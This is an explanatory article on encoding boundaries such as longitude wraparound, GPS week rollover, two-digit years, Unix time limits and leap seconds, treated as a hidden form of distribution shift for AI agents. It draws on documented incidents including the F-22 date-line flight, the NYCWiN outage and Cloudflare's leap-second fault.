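# Encoding boundaries as a hidden source of distribution shift, and how to test AI agents for them

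## What an encoding boundary is and why it counts as distribution shift

An encoding boundary is a point where the numbers that describe the world jump, repeat, run out or change meaning, although the world changes very little. Longitude has one in the Pacific at the 180° line, or antimeridian, where west becomes east. Clocks have one every autumn wherever people observe daylight saving time, because an hour repeats. Programmers have dealt with such points for decades, most famously at the turn of the year 2000. They also matter for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools or machinery over time. An agent gets much of its behaviour from data, which may contain few or no crossings of a given boundary.

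### The F-22 flight of February 2007

The best-known incident of this kind involved no AI, and its cause is still in dispute. On 11 February 2007, a group of US Air Force F-22 fighters turned back over the Pacific while flying from Hawaii to Okinawa on the aircraft's first overseas deployment. The Air Force's own account, *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), reported a software issue affecting the navigation system and gave no cause. *Software issues force Raptors to turn back* (Cole, 2007) quoted the commander of the 13th Air Force, who thought it "a minor issue". When the trade publication FlightGlobal asked about rumours concerning the date line, the Air Force confirmed a navigation software problem and declined to say more. By March it had given more detail. According to The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007), a "navigation anomaly" had disabled several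 computer systems, pilots had tried to reboot without success, and the Air Force was fixing about 87 jets.

The dramatic version comes from Don Shepperd, a retired Air Force major general, who told CNN that at the date line "all systems dumped", including navigation, fuel systems and part of the communications, and that tanker aircraft led the fighters home. He names no source in the transcript, which Defense Industry Daily reprinted in *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*.

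The longitude explanation came from the press. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* suggested that the change from west to east longitude caused the trouble, and The Register's *US Superfighter software glitch fixed* (2007) stated much the same as fact. Neither cited a source for it. Time magazine instead attributed the trouble to the change of date, reasoning that GPS receivers need precise times and dates. But GPS satellites broadcast one worldwide time, which does not change at the date line, so this explanation also requires the jets' software to have computed a local date. Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, disputed the date-line explanation and called the timing coincidental, according to an Orlando Sentinel story by Burnett and Cobbs that survives in the blog post *Perhaps They Should Have Tested More* (2007).

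The flight's route offers some support for the press account. Air Force officials told Time that the anomalies began about a third of the way through the flight. The Hawaiian base lies near 158° W and the base on Okinawa near 128° E, so the aircraft would reach the antimeridian 22 degrees into a journey of 74 degrees of longitude. The failure of several aircraft together also suggests a shared cause rather than a worn part. This evidence doesn't show whether the change in longitude or the change in date was responsible, since both happen at the same place. The flight is probably a case of an encoding boundary, but the Air Force and Lockheed did not disclose the mechanism.

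The number of aircraft is uncertain. Cole and FlightGlobal put it at twelve and The Honolulu Advertiser at six. In a fuller copy of the CNN transcript, posted by the forum user slatr, the anchor says both six and eight. The whole deployment was twelve jets. Two reached Okinawa on 16 February, according to the U.S. Air Force's *First F-22 Raptors arrive at Kadena*, and Johnson counted ten more that weekend. A spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that "multiple aircraft" had the problem, so the smaller figures may cover only the affected jets. The accounts also disagree about the day. Cole, writing in Honolulu, has the jets turning back on Saturday, 10 February. Both dates are probably right, because Okinawa is 19 hours ahead of Hawaii.

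### States, codes and actions

An encoding is the rule that turns a state of the world into the numbers, codes or text that a system receives. Write *s* for the state, *e* for the encoding, and π for the policy, the rule by which an agent picks its action *a*. Then

*a* = π(*e*(*s*)).

The policy receives only *e*(*s*), not *s*. In a working agent, *e* is usually a chain. For example, a sensor produces a voltage, a driver converts it to degrees, a database stores the degrees in a fixed-width field, and another program copies the field into a table or a prompt. Ordinary code like this, along with its clocks, databases and tools, makes up the agent's surrounding software, and any link in the chain can contain a boundary. A crossing is one passage of a running system over such a boundary.

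An encoding can fail in three ways.

An encoding can give nearby states very different values. A ship at 179.99° W that sails about two kilometres west arrives at 179.99° E. Written as a signed number, its longitude changes from −179.99 to +179.99, and a program that subtracts one from the other calculates a movement of 359.98 degrees. The right action has hardly changed, so a correct policy must give nearly the same answer at opposite ends of its input range. Neither plain subtraction nor fitting a model to data from one side ensures this. Moving the break to another meridian only moves the problem, because no single number can label a full circle without a jump or a repeat.

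Two different states can share one code. If *e*(*s*₁) = *e*(*s*₂), then π(*e*(*s*₁)) = π(*e*(*s*₂)) for any policy π. Suppose an agent has to start a pump once, at 01:30, on the night the clocks go back. Its clock shows 01:30 twice, an hour apart. More training will not help, because the encoding removes the difference before the policy receives its input. The policy needs additional input, such as a memory of having already started the pump or a timestamp in UTC (Coordinated Universal Time), which does not change when the clocks do.

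The same code can also come to mean something else. This happens when someone replaces *e* with a new rule *e*′ and the policy still treats *e*′(*s*) as though it were *e*(*s*). For example, if a supplier switches a traffic feed from kilometres to miles per hour, a car doing 80 km/h arrives as 50 instead of 80, and the unchanged policy treats it as though it were doing 50 km/h.

### The link to distribution shift

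Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes this as *p*_train ≠ *p*_test. It divides distribution shift into covariate shift, where the inputs change, label shift, where the mix of outcomes changes, and concept shift, where the relation between an input and the right answer changes.

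A deployed model receives the code *x* = *e*(*s*), so the distribution of *x* depends on both which states *s* occur and how *e* encodes them. When the ship crosses the antimeridian, *e* stays fixed and the ship moves only two kilometres, but its encoded longitude jumps to the opposite end of the range. This is a covariate shift much larger than the movement that caused it. A change of units can shift the distribution of *x* even when the states are exactly the same as before, because it changes *e*.

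Shared codes are harder to detect, because the distribution of *x* may not change. After a counter returns to zero, as the week number in the original GPS signal does, it can repeat numbers the system has handled before, but they now stand for different dates. This is concept shift, and a check of the inputs alone will miss it.

Encoding boundaries fall into five families:

| Family | Example | What goes wrong with the code |
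|---|---|---|
| Wraparound: a circular quantity returns to the start of its range | An aircraft turns by one degree and its heading passes from 359° to 0° | Nearby states get distant codes |
| Exhausted fields: a value outgrows the space for it | A two-digit year goes from 99 to 00 at midnight | Nearby states get distant codes, and 1900 and 2000 share one |
| Time that skips or repeats | 01:30 comes twice on the night the clocks go back | Two states share one code |
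| Changes of unit or record format | A speed feed switches from kilometres to miles per hour | The same code comes to mean something else |
| Values reserved for special meanings | A zero stands both for an idle user and for a failed lookup | Two states share one code |

The top two rows involve similar arithmetic, and rollover, the reset of a full counter, is often just a wraparound in binary. They differ in what the numbers represent. Directions are circular, so a heading of 0° after 359° is correct and software must learn to handle it, whereas a year of 00 after 99 has lost information because years are not circular. The boundary created by reserved values is easy to overlook because it isn't tied to a particular date or place. A system crosses it whenever a true reading equals the reserved value, or whenever a fault writes the reserved value into a field where the policy expects a reading.

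### How this differs from change in the world

Most discussions of distribution shift are about changes in the world, such as new customers, another city or worse weather. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes shift caused by changes in the environment, such as more rain or fog than the designers allowed for, and by faults in the hardware or software of the platform that carries the model. Encoding boundaries are closer to the platform faults, although at many boundaries every component meets its specification.

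The distinction matters because the data often don't show which kind occurred. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening can fall because subscribers are listening less, in which case more of them will leave. It can also fall because mismatched identifiers stopped the pipeline from finding some users' listening records, so the pipeline filled in zeros. Those users are listening as much as before and are no more likely to leave.

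The same team measured how much error results from assuming the wrong cause. On a public dataset, they simulated a change in behaviour and, by zeroing the activity of a random half of the rows, a failed match. They then estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, without using current outcomes. A method that assumes a changed population missed the true score by 0.01 when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the match had failed. A method with the opposite assumption missed by 0.05 under the failed match and by 0.41 under the change in behaviour. Assuming no change in performance would have missed by 0.09 under the failed match, so correcting for the wrong kind of shift was worse than not correcting. The cause also affects what to do next. A changed population may call for retraining, but a broken pipeline may need repair, since retraining on false zeros would teach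 the model that active listeners are inactive.

Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, studies the case where the encoding stays fixed and the world changes. Readings alone can't show whether a shift is of this kind. Suppose a sensor reading is *Z* = 2*Y* + ε, where *Y* is the quantity of interest, with variance 1, and ε is standard normal noise. If the readings in a new place follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 5, then *Y* has mean 1 there, provided the sensor responds as it did before. But the readings would also have mean 2 and variance 5 if *Y* still had mean 0 and a recalibration had added 2 to every reading. Collecting more readings would not distinguish the two explanations; that requires knowing something about the instrument.

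Knowing that the encoding is at fault also helps an engineer decide what to repair. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021) deals with shifts such as images becoming brighter or blurrier. It starts from the intuition that updating only the early layers of a network can undo many of these shifts, because the later layers can keep using the same features. In terms of the formula, the repair belongs in *e* or close to it, and π can stay the same. Encoding boundaries, unlike bad weather, are also usually documented. For example, charts show the antimeridian, and the specification gives the width of a date field.

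### Why the cause stays hidden

Each value at a boundary can be valid. A longitude of 179.99, a speed of 50 and a listening count of zero are all in range, so a check on single values passes them. Averages are more informative but ambiguous. Switching from kilometres per hour to miles per hour lowers every recorded speed by 38 per cent, but heavy congestion might lower the average by a similar amount.

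Monitoring has the same weakness. Alerts on shifted data show that something has changed but not why (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*), and engineers often have to trace the source by hand. The size of a shift is also a poor guide to the damage it does. In the streaming case, Leest and colleagues simulated five faults over twelve weeks of data. A failed join in week 6 affected a substantial share of the records, but repairing it would have gained little, whereas a change of monetary units in week 9 was by far the most valuable fault to repair. Outcomes took 37 days to arrive, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed either fault in time.

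Usually, nothing signals a problem before a system crosses the boundary. The F-22 squadron had been operational since December 2005 and had already deployed to Utah and Alaska, according to Code One's *Raptors Deploy*. Its bases there, Hill in Utah and Elmendorf near Anchorage, lie near 112° W and 150° W, well east of the antimeridian. Those flights tested the software only at the longitudes they covered, no matter how many hours they totaled.

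Learned models have this problem in a worse form, because test data constrain a model only on the codes they contain. Two models can agree on those codes and disagree on others. For example, *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) reports that models trained on different subsets of the features were indistinguishable under standard evaluation but diverged systematically on data from a later period. Although that shift was not an encoding boundary, the same reasoning applies, so a good score on one side of a boundary is weak evidence of performance on the other.

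Spare equipment may not help either. Backups protect against independent faults, but identical units with the same *e* reach the boundary together. Shepperd made a similar point on CNN, saying that an aircraft has multiple systems and is in real trouble when they all fail at once. The tankers flying with the F-22s had older navigation equipment, which The Register reported kept working.

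## List the counters and date fields that will run out

Since a running system usually gives no sign of a boundary ahead, whoever prepares it has to look for the boundaries beforehand. Counters and date fields are a good place to start, because simple arithmetic gives the date on which each one fails. For each field, write down how many values it can hold (*N*), when the count started (*t*₀) and how long one tick lasts (τ). The count runs out at

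*T* = *t*₀ + *N*τ.

A field of *n* bits can hold 2ⁿ different values. If the field is signed, half of those values stand for negative numbers, which leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ for counting up from zero. A field of two decimal digits can hold 100 different values.

Finding the fields takes longer than calculating when they will run out. They can be in sensor firmware, network messages, database columns, file formats and the patterns that programs use to recognise dates in text. Most will be harmless. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) cites a pre-2000 check by the food company Kraft of 832 of the small computers that control its factory machinery. About a tenth used dates, and 4 per cent of those, or roughly three controllers, had date problems in 2000. Kraft still had to find them, because it would have to stop any process whose controller gave errors.

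### The GPS week number

GPS satellites broadcast the date as a week number and a time within the week. The original civil signal has a 10-bit week number, and the count began at the start of 6 January 1980. Ten bits cover 1,024 weeks, so the week number returns to zero every 7,168 days. The first three resets fall on 22 August 1999, 7 April 2019 and 21 November 2038. These dates are in GPS time, which has no leap seconds and was 18 seconds ahead of UTC in 2019. The US government's page *GPS Week Number Rollover* therefore puts the 2019 reset at 23:59:42 UTC on 6 April and the next one on 20 November 2038.

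A table in the U.S. Naval Observatory's *GPS Week Number Rollover* lists the same broadcast week number, 0, for the weeks beginning 22 August 1999 and 7 April 2019. The receiver must add the right multiple of 1,024 to get the actual week. A receiver that misses the 2019 rollover reports 7 April 2019 as 22 August 1999 and stays 7,168 days behind. The Department of the Air Force's *2017 Public Interface Control Working Group and Forum for the NAVSTAR GPS* (2019) warned of this result about ten weeks before the rollover.

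A GPS receiver with the wrong date often still reports the right position, so an agent could receive a correct position with a date in 1999. In *Timing Criticality & GPS 1024 Week Rollover*, a Naval Observatory presentation, Powers (2017) reasons that the position should still be right because GPS time remains consistent with itself, but that wrong time tags could corrupt data at the system level.

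Newer GPS signals have a 13-bit week number, which lasts 8,192 weeks, until 6 January 2137. This only helps receivers that use those signals.

### What failed in April 2019

The 2019 reset was predictable decades in advance, and most equipment kept working. A year before the reset, the US Department of Homeland Security's *Upcoming Global Positioning System Week Number Rollover Event* urged operators to ask manufacturers about their receivers and to install current firmware. Three days before, the FAA's *Global Positioning System (GPS) Week Number Rollover Event* told airlines to expect certified equipment to work, but did not rule out that some devices were non-compliant. Inside GNSS's *GPS Rollover Hamstrings New York City Wireless Network* (2019) judged the event relatively trouble-free, given the millions of receivers in use.

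Some Boeing aircraft were among the exceptions. Ars Technica's *Somebody forgot to upgrade*, which relied partly on social media, reported delayed or cancelled flights on as many as 15 Boeing 777s and 787s in China, and a KLM 777 that left Amsterdam for Bogotá seven hours late. A photograph from one delayed 787 showed a date in 1999 on the navigation display. Honeywell, which supplies the navigation software for both types, had issued two letters in March about the rollover. According to GPS World's *GPS Week Rollover grounds Aussie weather balloons, Boeing planes*, Boeing acknowledged that "a limited number of 787 airplanes" had displayed the wrong date.

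The best-documented failure is that of New York City's municipal wireless network, NYCWiN, whose radio sites use GPS to stay synchronised. The city hired the consultancy Gartner to investigate, and its *NYCWiN Incident Assessment* (2019) found that about ten city agencies had been without full service for up to 11 days. After the GPS week number reset, the control centre began receiving alerts that sites had lost their lock on GPS. The sites kept running on stored time and location data, but as those data expired, the sites lost synchronisation and went down one by one overnight. The New York Times reported that the network went down at 7:59 p.m., the minute of the reset, according to a passage copied to a mailing list by Inglis (2019) in *GPS Week Number Rollover Apr 6/7*. Gartner's slower sequence is probably more accurate, since it is based on interviews with the city and its vendors.

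Updated firmware was already for sale, but the network's support contractor, Northrop Grumman, would have had to visit every site to install it. According to Gartner, nobody raised the option with the city in advance. The city was also planning to retire the network, so it had less reason to look closely at ageing parts. Press reports collected by Inside GNSS said officials lost contact with the traffic lights at 12,389 intersections and would not know if one stopped working unless someone reported it.

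Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, which normally launches 56 weather balloons a day from 38 places, stopped launching them on 8 April, a day after its supplier told it about the fault. The balloons carry GPS-tracked instruments, and the rollover had disrupted the equipment's communications, GPS World reported. In the United States, 19 coastal and marine weather stations went out of service until technicians could reach them, according to an Eos article that Inglis also quoted.

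### Why some devices fail on other dates

Many receivers resolve the missing multiple of 1,024 with a pivot, which is the earliest week the device accepts as possible. If the pivot is week *P* and the satellites broadcast *w*, the receiver calculates

week = *P* + ((*w* − *P*) mod 1024).

Suppose the firmware dates from March 1999 and has *P* = 1000. When the satellites broadcast week 5 that September, the formula gives 1029, which is correct, so the device handles the August 1999 rollover. It keeps working through week 2023. In week 2024, which began on 21 October 2018, the satellites broadcast week 1000 and the device's date jumps back to March 1999. This happens more than five months before the official rollover in April 2019.

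The Department of Homeland Security described the same effect for devices that count from the date of their firmware. The failure date then depends on the device, and no public calendar lists it. Powers names receivers that failed in December 2014, February 2016, August 2016 and July 2017. The manufacturer of the last receiver had posted a notice that spring, but many users did not check. That receiver failed on 22 July 2017. Subtracting 7,168 days gives 6 December 1997, which is presumably close to the pivot date in its firmware. Jackson Labs, which makes timing equipment, reported that early rollovers in February 2016 and July 2017 had disabled a number of first-responder and financial systems.

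Consumer products have had the same trouble. A reset can also make GPS positions inaccurate. According to Apple's *Update your iPhone or iPad software*, from 3 November 2019, almost seven months after the official reset, some models from 2012 and earlier needed an update to keep an accurate GPS position. In 2017, clocks in Honda and Acura cars from 1999 to 2004 went back to 1998, according to Engadget's *Shoddy coding has some Honda cars stuck in the year 2002*, which covers a similar fault in newer models.

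A safety check can also create a boundary where the signal has none. GPSD is a free program that reads GPS receivers and can pass their time to the servers that other computers use to set their clocks. *A GPSD time warp* (Edge, 2021) explains a fault in versions 3.20 to 3.22. After working out the full week number correctly, the program checked whether it was greater than 2180 while the leap second count was still below 19. If so, the program treated the week as impossibly far in the future and subtracted 1024.

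The maintainer, Gary Miller, had meant to use the week containing 31 December 2022, which is week 2242, but miscalculated. Week 2181 began on 24 October 2021. Subtracting 1,024 gives week 1157, which began on 10 March 2002. The Red Hat bug report by Murphy (2021), *GPSD time will jump back 1024 weeks at after week=2180 (23-October-2021)*, quotes an earlier warning that gives 3 March 2002. That date comes from subtracting 1,024 weeks from the start of week 2180, which the check still accepted.

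Another programmer, Stephen Williams, found the fault in July 2021 while testing a related version of the code, and Miller removed the check from the path that handles live signals. Little happened in October. In the forum thread *NTP (GPSd) : Back to 2002 at Oct 24th?*, started by Marco, operators of public time servers found two that might have been affected. Time servers normally compare several sources and ignore one that disagrees with the rest. A device that took its time only from a faulty copy of GPSD would not have had this protection.

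### Two-digit years and windowing

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, came from programs that stored 1975 as 75. This was sensible in the 1960s, because punched cards had 80 columns and storage was expensive. A two-digit field that counts years from 1900 holds 100 values, so it runs out at the start of 2000. From then on, subtracting 1999 from 2000 gives 00 − 99 = −99 years, and a list sorted by date puts the newest records first.

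The wrong date was sometimes in 1980 instead of 1900. Thomas explains that DOS, the operating system on many personal computers, accepted dates only from 1980 to 2099. If the computer's clock supplied a date outside that range, DOS changed it to 1 April 1980. Some programs also used the year 99 to mark the last record in a file, and these could fail in 1999. It is therefore useful to record both when a field will run out and what it will show afterwards.

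The thorough repair was to store four-digit years, but this was slow. Archives of IT, a British archive of computing history, gives an estimate that one programmer could correct about 100,000 lines of code a year. At that rate, General Motors' two billion lines alone would have taken one person 20,000 years. Many organisations chose windowing instead, which keeps two digits and guesses the century from a pivot year. Some PC start-up software, for example, read 00 to 79 as 2000 to 2079 and 80 to 99 as 1980 to 1999. This is the same method as the GPS pivot, with a window of 100 years instead of 1,024 weeks. In *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?*, Ducklin describes windowing as moving the problem instead of fixing it, because the program still fails when real dates reach the edge of the window.

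The documented failures in 2000 were mostly small. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists delayed Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies, problems with emergency calls in several places, a degraded spy satellite system and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange. The committee found hundreds of reported problems but no serious disruption, after US organisations had spent an estimated $100 billion on the problem. The true number of failures was probably higher, because companies had no incentive to report theirs and 32 countries officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had described many there. The committee also noted that most repairs abroad were temporary and made by setting the clocks back.

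A window with a pivot of 20 reads 19 as 2019 and 20 as 1920, so it fails on 1 January 2020. The press attributed several failures that month to such windows, but the evidence is weak in the best-known case, in which parking meters in New York and dozens of other American cities began refusing cards. Electricians working 12-hour shifts had to reconfigure about 14,000 meters in New York. CBS News' *Parking Meters Across NYC Not Accepting Credit Cards* reported the city's explanation that the software had an "established end date" of 1 January 2020, which the vendor, Flowbird, had never updated. In a statement included in NYC DOT's *DOT Issues Update on Credit Card Payment Outage at Municipal Parking Meters* (2020), Flowbird blamed an anti-fraud setting. Ducklin doubted that this was a Y2K-type fault because the failure seemed to have begun on 2 January, but the city's release dates the first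 rejections to 1 January. Even so, neither the city's explanation nor Flowbird's involves a guessed century. An end date in a settings file still belongs on the list.

Splunk, a program for searching logs, had a clearer two-digit limit, although its notice does not describe it as a Y2K repair. According to Splunk's *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020*, the program recognised dates using a file of text patterns that accepted only two-digit years beginning with 9, 0 or 1, or 1990 to 2019. From 2020, unpatched copies could give new events the wrong date, and customers could correct this only by patching the program and reloading the data. An agent investigating a fault could search the last hour of such logs and find nothing.

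The same file also recognised Unix time, the count of seconds since the start of 1970, only up to 1,599,999,999, or 12:26:39 UTC on 13 September 2020. The replacement patterns in Splunk's notice accept two-digit years only up to 29 and Unix times only up to 1,699,999,999, a value that clocks passed on 14 November 2023. An inventory should therefore include repairs like these.

### The limits of 2036 and 2038

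Many systems store Unix time as a signed 32-bit number, whose largest value is 2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647. That many seconds is 24,855 days and 11,647 seconds, so a count from the start of 1970 reaches its limit at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later, the number becomes negative and the clock shows 20:45:52 UTC on 13 December 1901, which matches the time given in hack.lu's *2038 is gonna be epoch!* (2025).

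The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to set their clocks over a network, has a similar field. It counts seconds from the start of 1900 in an unsigned 32-bit number, which will return to zero at 06:28:16 UTC on 7 February 2036. Software that cannot distinguish one cycle of the count from the next will then read the date as 1900. SecurityWeek's *The Y2K38 Bug Is a Vulnerability, Not Just a Date Problem* attributes this risk to older versions of NTP.

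| Field | Values available | Count starts | Tick | Runs out | Faulty reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit year | 100 | 1900 | 1 year | 1 January 2000 | 1900 |
| GPS week, 10 bits | 1,024 | 6 January 1980 | 1 week | 7 April 2019, then 21 November 2038 (GPS time) | 7,168 days early |
| GPS week, 13 bits | 8,192 | 6 January 1980 | 1 week | 6 January 2137 (GPS time) | 6 January 1980 |
| NTP seconds, unsigned 32 bits | 4,294,967,296 | 1 January 1900 | 1 second | 7 February 2036 | 1 January 1900 |
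| Unix seconds, signed 32 bits | 2,147,483,648 | 1 January 1970 | 1 second | 19 January 2038 | 13 December 1901 |

### Boundaries that arrive early

A system can cross one of these boundaries long before the date *T* in the table, for example when a program handles future dates. A program that looks ahead by a period *h* can fail at *T* − *h*. Thomas repeats a story that in the late 1980s the British retailer Marks and Spencer rejected a delivery of tinned meat because its computer read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900. Security passes and library cards caused similar failures throughout the 1990s. Similarly, a program that stores the final payment date of a 15-year loan in signed 32-bit Unix time has been at risk since January 2023.

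The other reason is that a device crosses the boundary when its own clock reaches it, whatever the true date is. A false time signal can therefore trigger a 2038 failure today. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-55067 Detail* (2025) describes this weakness in the TLS4B, a gauge that monitors fuel tanks. When the gauge's clock reaches 19 January 2038, it resets to 13 December 1901. This disrupts leak detection and may stop users from logging in or seeing the tank's history. Someone able to manipulate the gauge's time could cause these failures deliberately. The vulnerability has a severity score of 7.1 out of 10.

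SecurityWeek reported that the security researcher Pedro Umbelino had confirmed year-2038 faults in other products, including cars, routers, printers and alarms, and had identified hundreds of thousands of potentially affected devices exposed to the internet. That count is of devices that may have the fault, not devices that failed a test. Dover Fueling Solutions, another maker of tank gauges, has confirmed that its ProGauge products are vulnerable and has released updates.

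Each entry on the list therefore needs a note of where the device gets its time and who can change it, including any agent with permission to set clocks on the machines it administers.

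## List the clock and calendar changes that skip or repeat time

We can calculate when a counter will run out, but committees and governments decide when clocks and calendars skip or repeat time. This part of the inventory therefore has to come from their announcements, and someone has to keep it up to date. The largest recent change came on 15 October 2026, when the world's timekeepers voted to stop adjusting UTC with leap seconds.

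### How a leap second works

UTC runs at the rate of atomic clocks, but the Earth's rotation is slightly irregular. Astronomers track the rotation with a separate time scale, UT1. *Resolution 4 of the 27th CGPM* (International Bureau of Weights and Measures [BIPM], 2022) sets out the old rule that timekeepers apply a leap second when they expect the difference between UT1 and UTC to approach 0.9 seconds. They have added 27 leap seconds since 1972 and have never removed one.

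The last leap second came at the end of 31 December 2016. UTC went from 23:59:59 to 23:59:60 and then to 00:00:00. The extra second occurred at the same instant everywhere, at 18:59:60 in New York and 07:59:60 the next morning in Beijing, according to Explaining Science's *The Quiet Demise of the Leap Second* (2026).

Unix time has no number for 23:59:60, because its definition gives every day exactly 86,400 seconds. A typical Linux machine repeats a number instead:

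| UTC | Unix time |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2016, 23:59:59 | 1,483,228,799 |
| 31 December 2016, 23:59:60 | 1,483,228,799 |
| 1 January 2017, 00:00:00 | 1,483,228,800 |

Two different seconds share one code, which can make a computed duration negative. Suppose one event happens at 23:59:59.9 and another 0.2 seconds later, at 23:59:60.1. Their Unix times end in 799.9 and 799.1, so a program that subtracts the first from the second gets −0.8 seconds. A program can avoid this problem by measuring durations with the operating system's monotonic clock, which only counts forward and has no connection with the date.

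### The Linux fault of 2012

The leap second of 30 June 2012 caused trouble at LinkedIn, Reddit and the airline Qantas, as Dickinson (2026), in *The Leap Second is History. Long Live the 'Leap Hour'*, recalls. Many of that night's failures came from a fault in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system:

1. The kernel kept a main clock. Its high-resolution timers, which wake programs after short waits, kept their own record of how to work out the time of day.
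2. At the leap second, the kernel moved the main clock back by one second but did not update the timers' record. The timers were now one second ahead.
3. A program read the main clock and asked the kernel to wake it 0.2 seconds later. According to the timers, that moment had passed 0.8 seconds earlier, so they woke the program immediately.
4. The program found nothing to do and asked to wait again. It repeated this as fast as the processor allowed.

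Programs that waited several seconds at a time only woke one second early. Those that relied on short waits, including many written in Java, could use all of a machine's processing power. This continued long after the leap second, until someone restarted the machine or set its clock. Setting the clock to the time it already showed was enough, because this made the kernel update the timers' record.

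Two copies of the time inside one machine disagreed. The main clock was correct throughout, so a monitor that compared it with a reference would not have detected the problem.

### Cloudflare's negative duration

Gometz's *International timekeepers to vote on changing the leap second* (2026) lists Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's address system for many websites, among the companies that have had leap-second outages. Its failure began at midnight UTC on 1 January 2017. To answer some queries, Cloudflare's software had to ask other servers, and it preferred the ones that replied fastest. It timed each reply by reading the clock before and after, but the programming language, Go, provided the ordinary clock rather than a monotonic one.

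When the clock went back, some replies appeared to arrive before the software had requested them. The software kept a running average of reply times for each server, and a few negative measurements could push an average below zero. The software then passed this average to a function that picks a random number between zero and a given limit, and that stops the program if the limit is not positive. The programmers had replaced a limit of zero with a default, but they had not anticipated a negative one.

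The repair changed one character so that the check caught negative values as well as zero, and engineers had installed it everywhere by 06:45 UTC. At its peak, the fault affected about 0.2 per cent of the address queries reaching Cloudflare. Later in 2017, Go's developers added monotonic readings to the language's standard clock function, which removed this source of error for other programs too.

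### Smearing, and what happens when clocks are mixed

Google avoided the repeated second in 2016 by spreading it over 20 hours, from 14:00 UTC on 31 December to 10:00 UTC on 1 January, as Explaining Science describes. Engineers call this smearing. The period contains 72,001 real seconds, and the smeared clock counts 72,000. Each smeared second is therefore about 14 millionths of a second too long, which few programs would notice. If *t* is the number of real seconds since the smear began, the clock has advanced by

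*S*(*t*) = (72,000 / 72,001) *t*.

By midnight the smeared clock is half a second behind UTC. UTC then adds the leap second, 23:59:60, which puts the smeared clock half a second ahead. The gap shrinks to zero by 10:00.

A smear works well as long as every machine uses it. Suppose a machine on ordinary UTC sends a message at 23:59:59.00 and a machine on smeared time receives it 10 milliseconds later. The receiver's clock shows 23:59:58.51, so the message seems to have taken −0.49 seconds to arrive. After midnight, the same thing happens to messages travelling the other way. An agent that sorts the two machines' logs by time can find a reply listed before its request and misjudge which event caused the other.

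Two smears can also disagree. Some operators used a 24-hour smear from noon to noon, which was already about 83 milliseconds behind UTC when Google's began. That gap is enough to put the timestamps of events on a fast network in the wrong order. BIPM warned in 2022 that operators had developed these methods without an agreed standard and that the differences threatened the synchronisation of critical infrastructure.

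Most satellite navigation systems, including GPS, do not apply leap seconds to their own time, but Russia's GLONASS does, according to *Report from the CCTF* (Dimarcq and Tavella, 2025). The CCTF advises BIPM's governing bodies on time. Because time sources differ in this way, an inventory should note each source's time scale and accuracy, and whether its operator smears leap seconds.

### The vote to let UTC drift

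On 15 October 2026, the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM), the assembly of BIPM's member states, voted in Versailles to adopt Resolution 5, which raises the permitted difference between UT1 and UTC to 3,600 seconds (one hour) from 20 May 2027. NICT's *第28回国際度量衡総会（CGPM）でうるう秒の実質的な廃⽌が決定* (2026), a notice from the institute that keeps Japan's standard time, describes this as the effective abolition of the leap second.

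The conference had already agreed in 2022 to raise the limit by 2035 because leap seconds risked serious faults in digital networks, network operators were handling them in incompatible ways, and the growing use of other time scales threatened UTC's position as the single reference. Dimarcq and Tavella point out that telecommunications standards already allow networks to use GPS time instead.

The prospect of a negative leap second brought the date forward. The Earth's rotation has sped up recently, and the average day was shorter than 24 hours between 2021 and 2025. If this had continued, timekeepers would eventually have had to remove a second, so that 23:59:58 was followed directly by 00:00:00. Nobody has ever done this, and much software has never had to handle it. Tavella, who directs BIPM's time department, told Gometz that waiting until 2035 carried a 30 per cent risk of a negative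 leap second. When BIPM asked users whether they could accept that, they said "even 10 percent risk is too much".

Estimates of how long the new limit will last vary widely. 钟 (2026), in *国际计量局通过决议*, reports an expert view of more than 3,000 years, while Dimarcq and Tavella expect about a millennium. The shorter estimate is easy to reproduce. Explaining Science gives the long-term slowing of the Earth as 1.8 milliseconds per day per century. If the day is now close to 24 hours, then after *T* centuries the accumulated difference is about

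½ × 0.0018 × 36,525 × *T*² ≈ 33*T*² seconds.

This reaches 3,600 seconds when *T* is about 10.5, or after roughly 1,050 years. The Earth's rotation is too irregular for the exact figure to be reliable, but 3,000 years looks too long at that rate.

### Objections and unfinished work

One objection, raised by Ewell (2024) on an internet standards mailing list, is that changing the clock by a minute or more at once would be far more disruptive than changing it by single seconds. Ewell expected that nobody now responsible would ever have to make such a change. The objection seems right, because many programs store times in UTC to avoid the hour that local clocks skip or repeat, and a leap hour would create the same problem in UTC itself. However, people would have centuries to prepare or to raise the limit again.

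The short notice is a more immediate concern. The conference voted only seven months before the new limit takes effect, while ITU Resolution 655, which the International Telecommunication Union revised in 2023, anticipates a transition of up to 15 years to allow for the lifetime of existing equipment. Russia voted against the 2022 plan because it wanted until 2040. In March 2026, BIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting* recorded that most member states wanted the change as soon as possible, but some might still have concerns. According to the minutes, even countries with critical systems that tolerate only a smaller difference mostly did not expect a problem, because those systems could be updated over decades or had short-term solutions.

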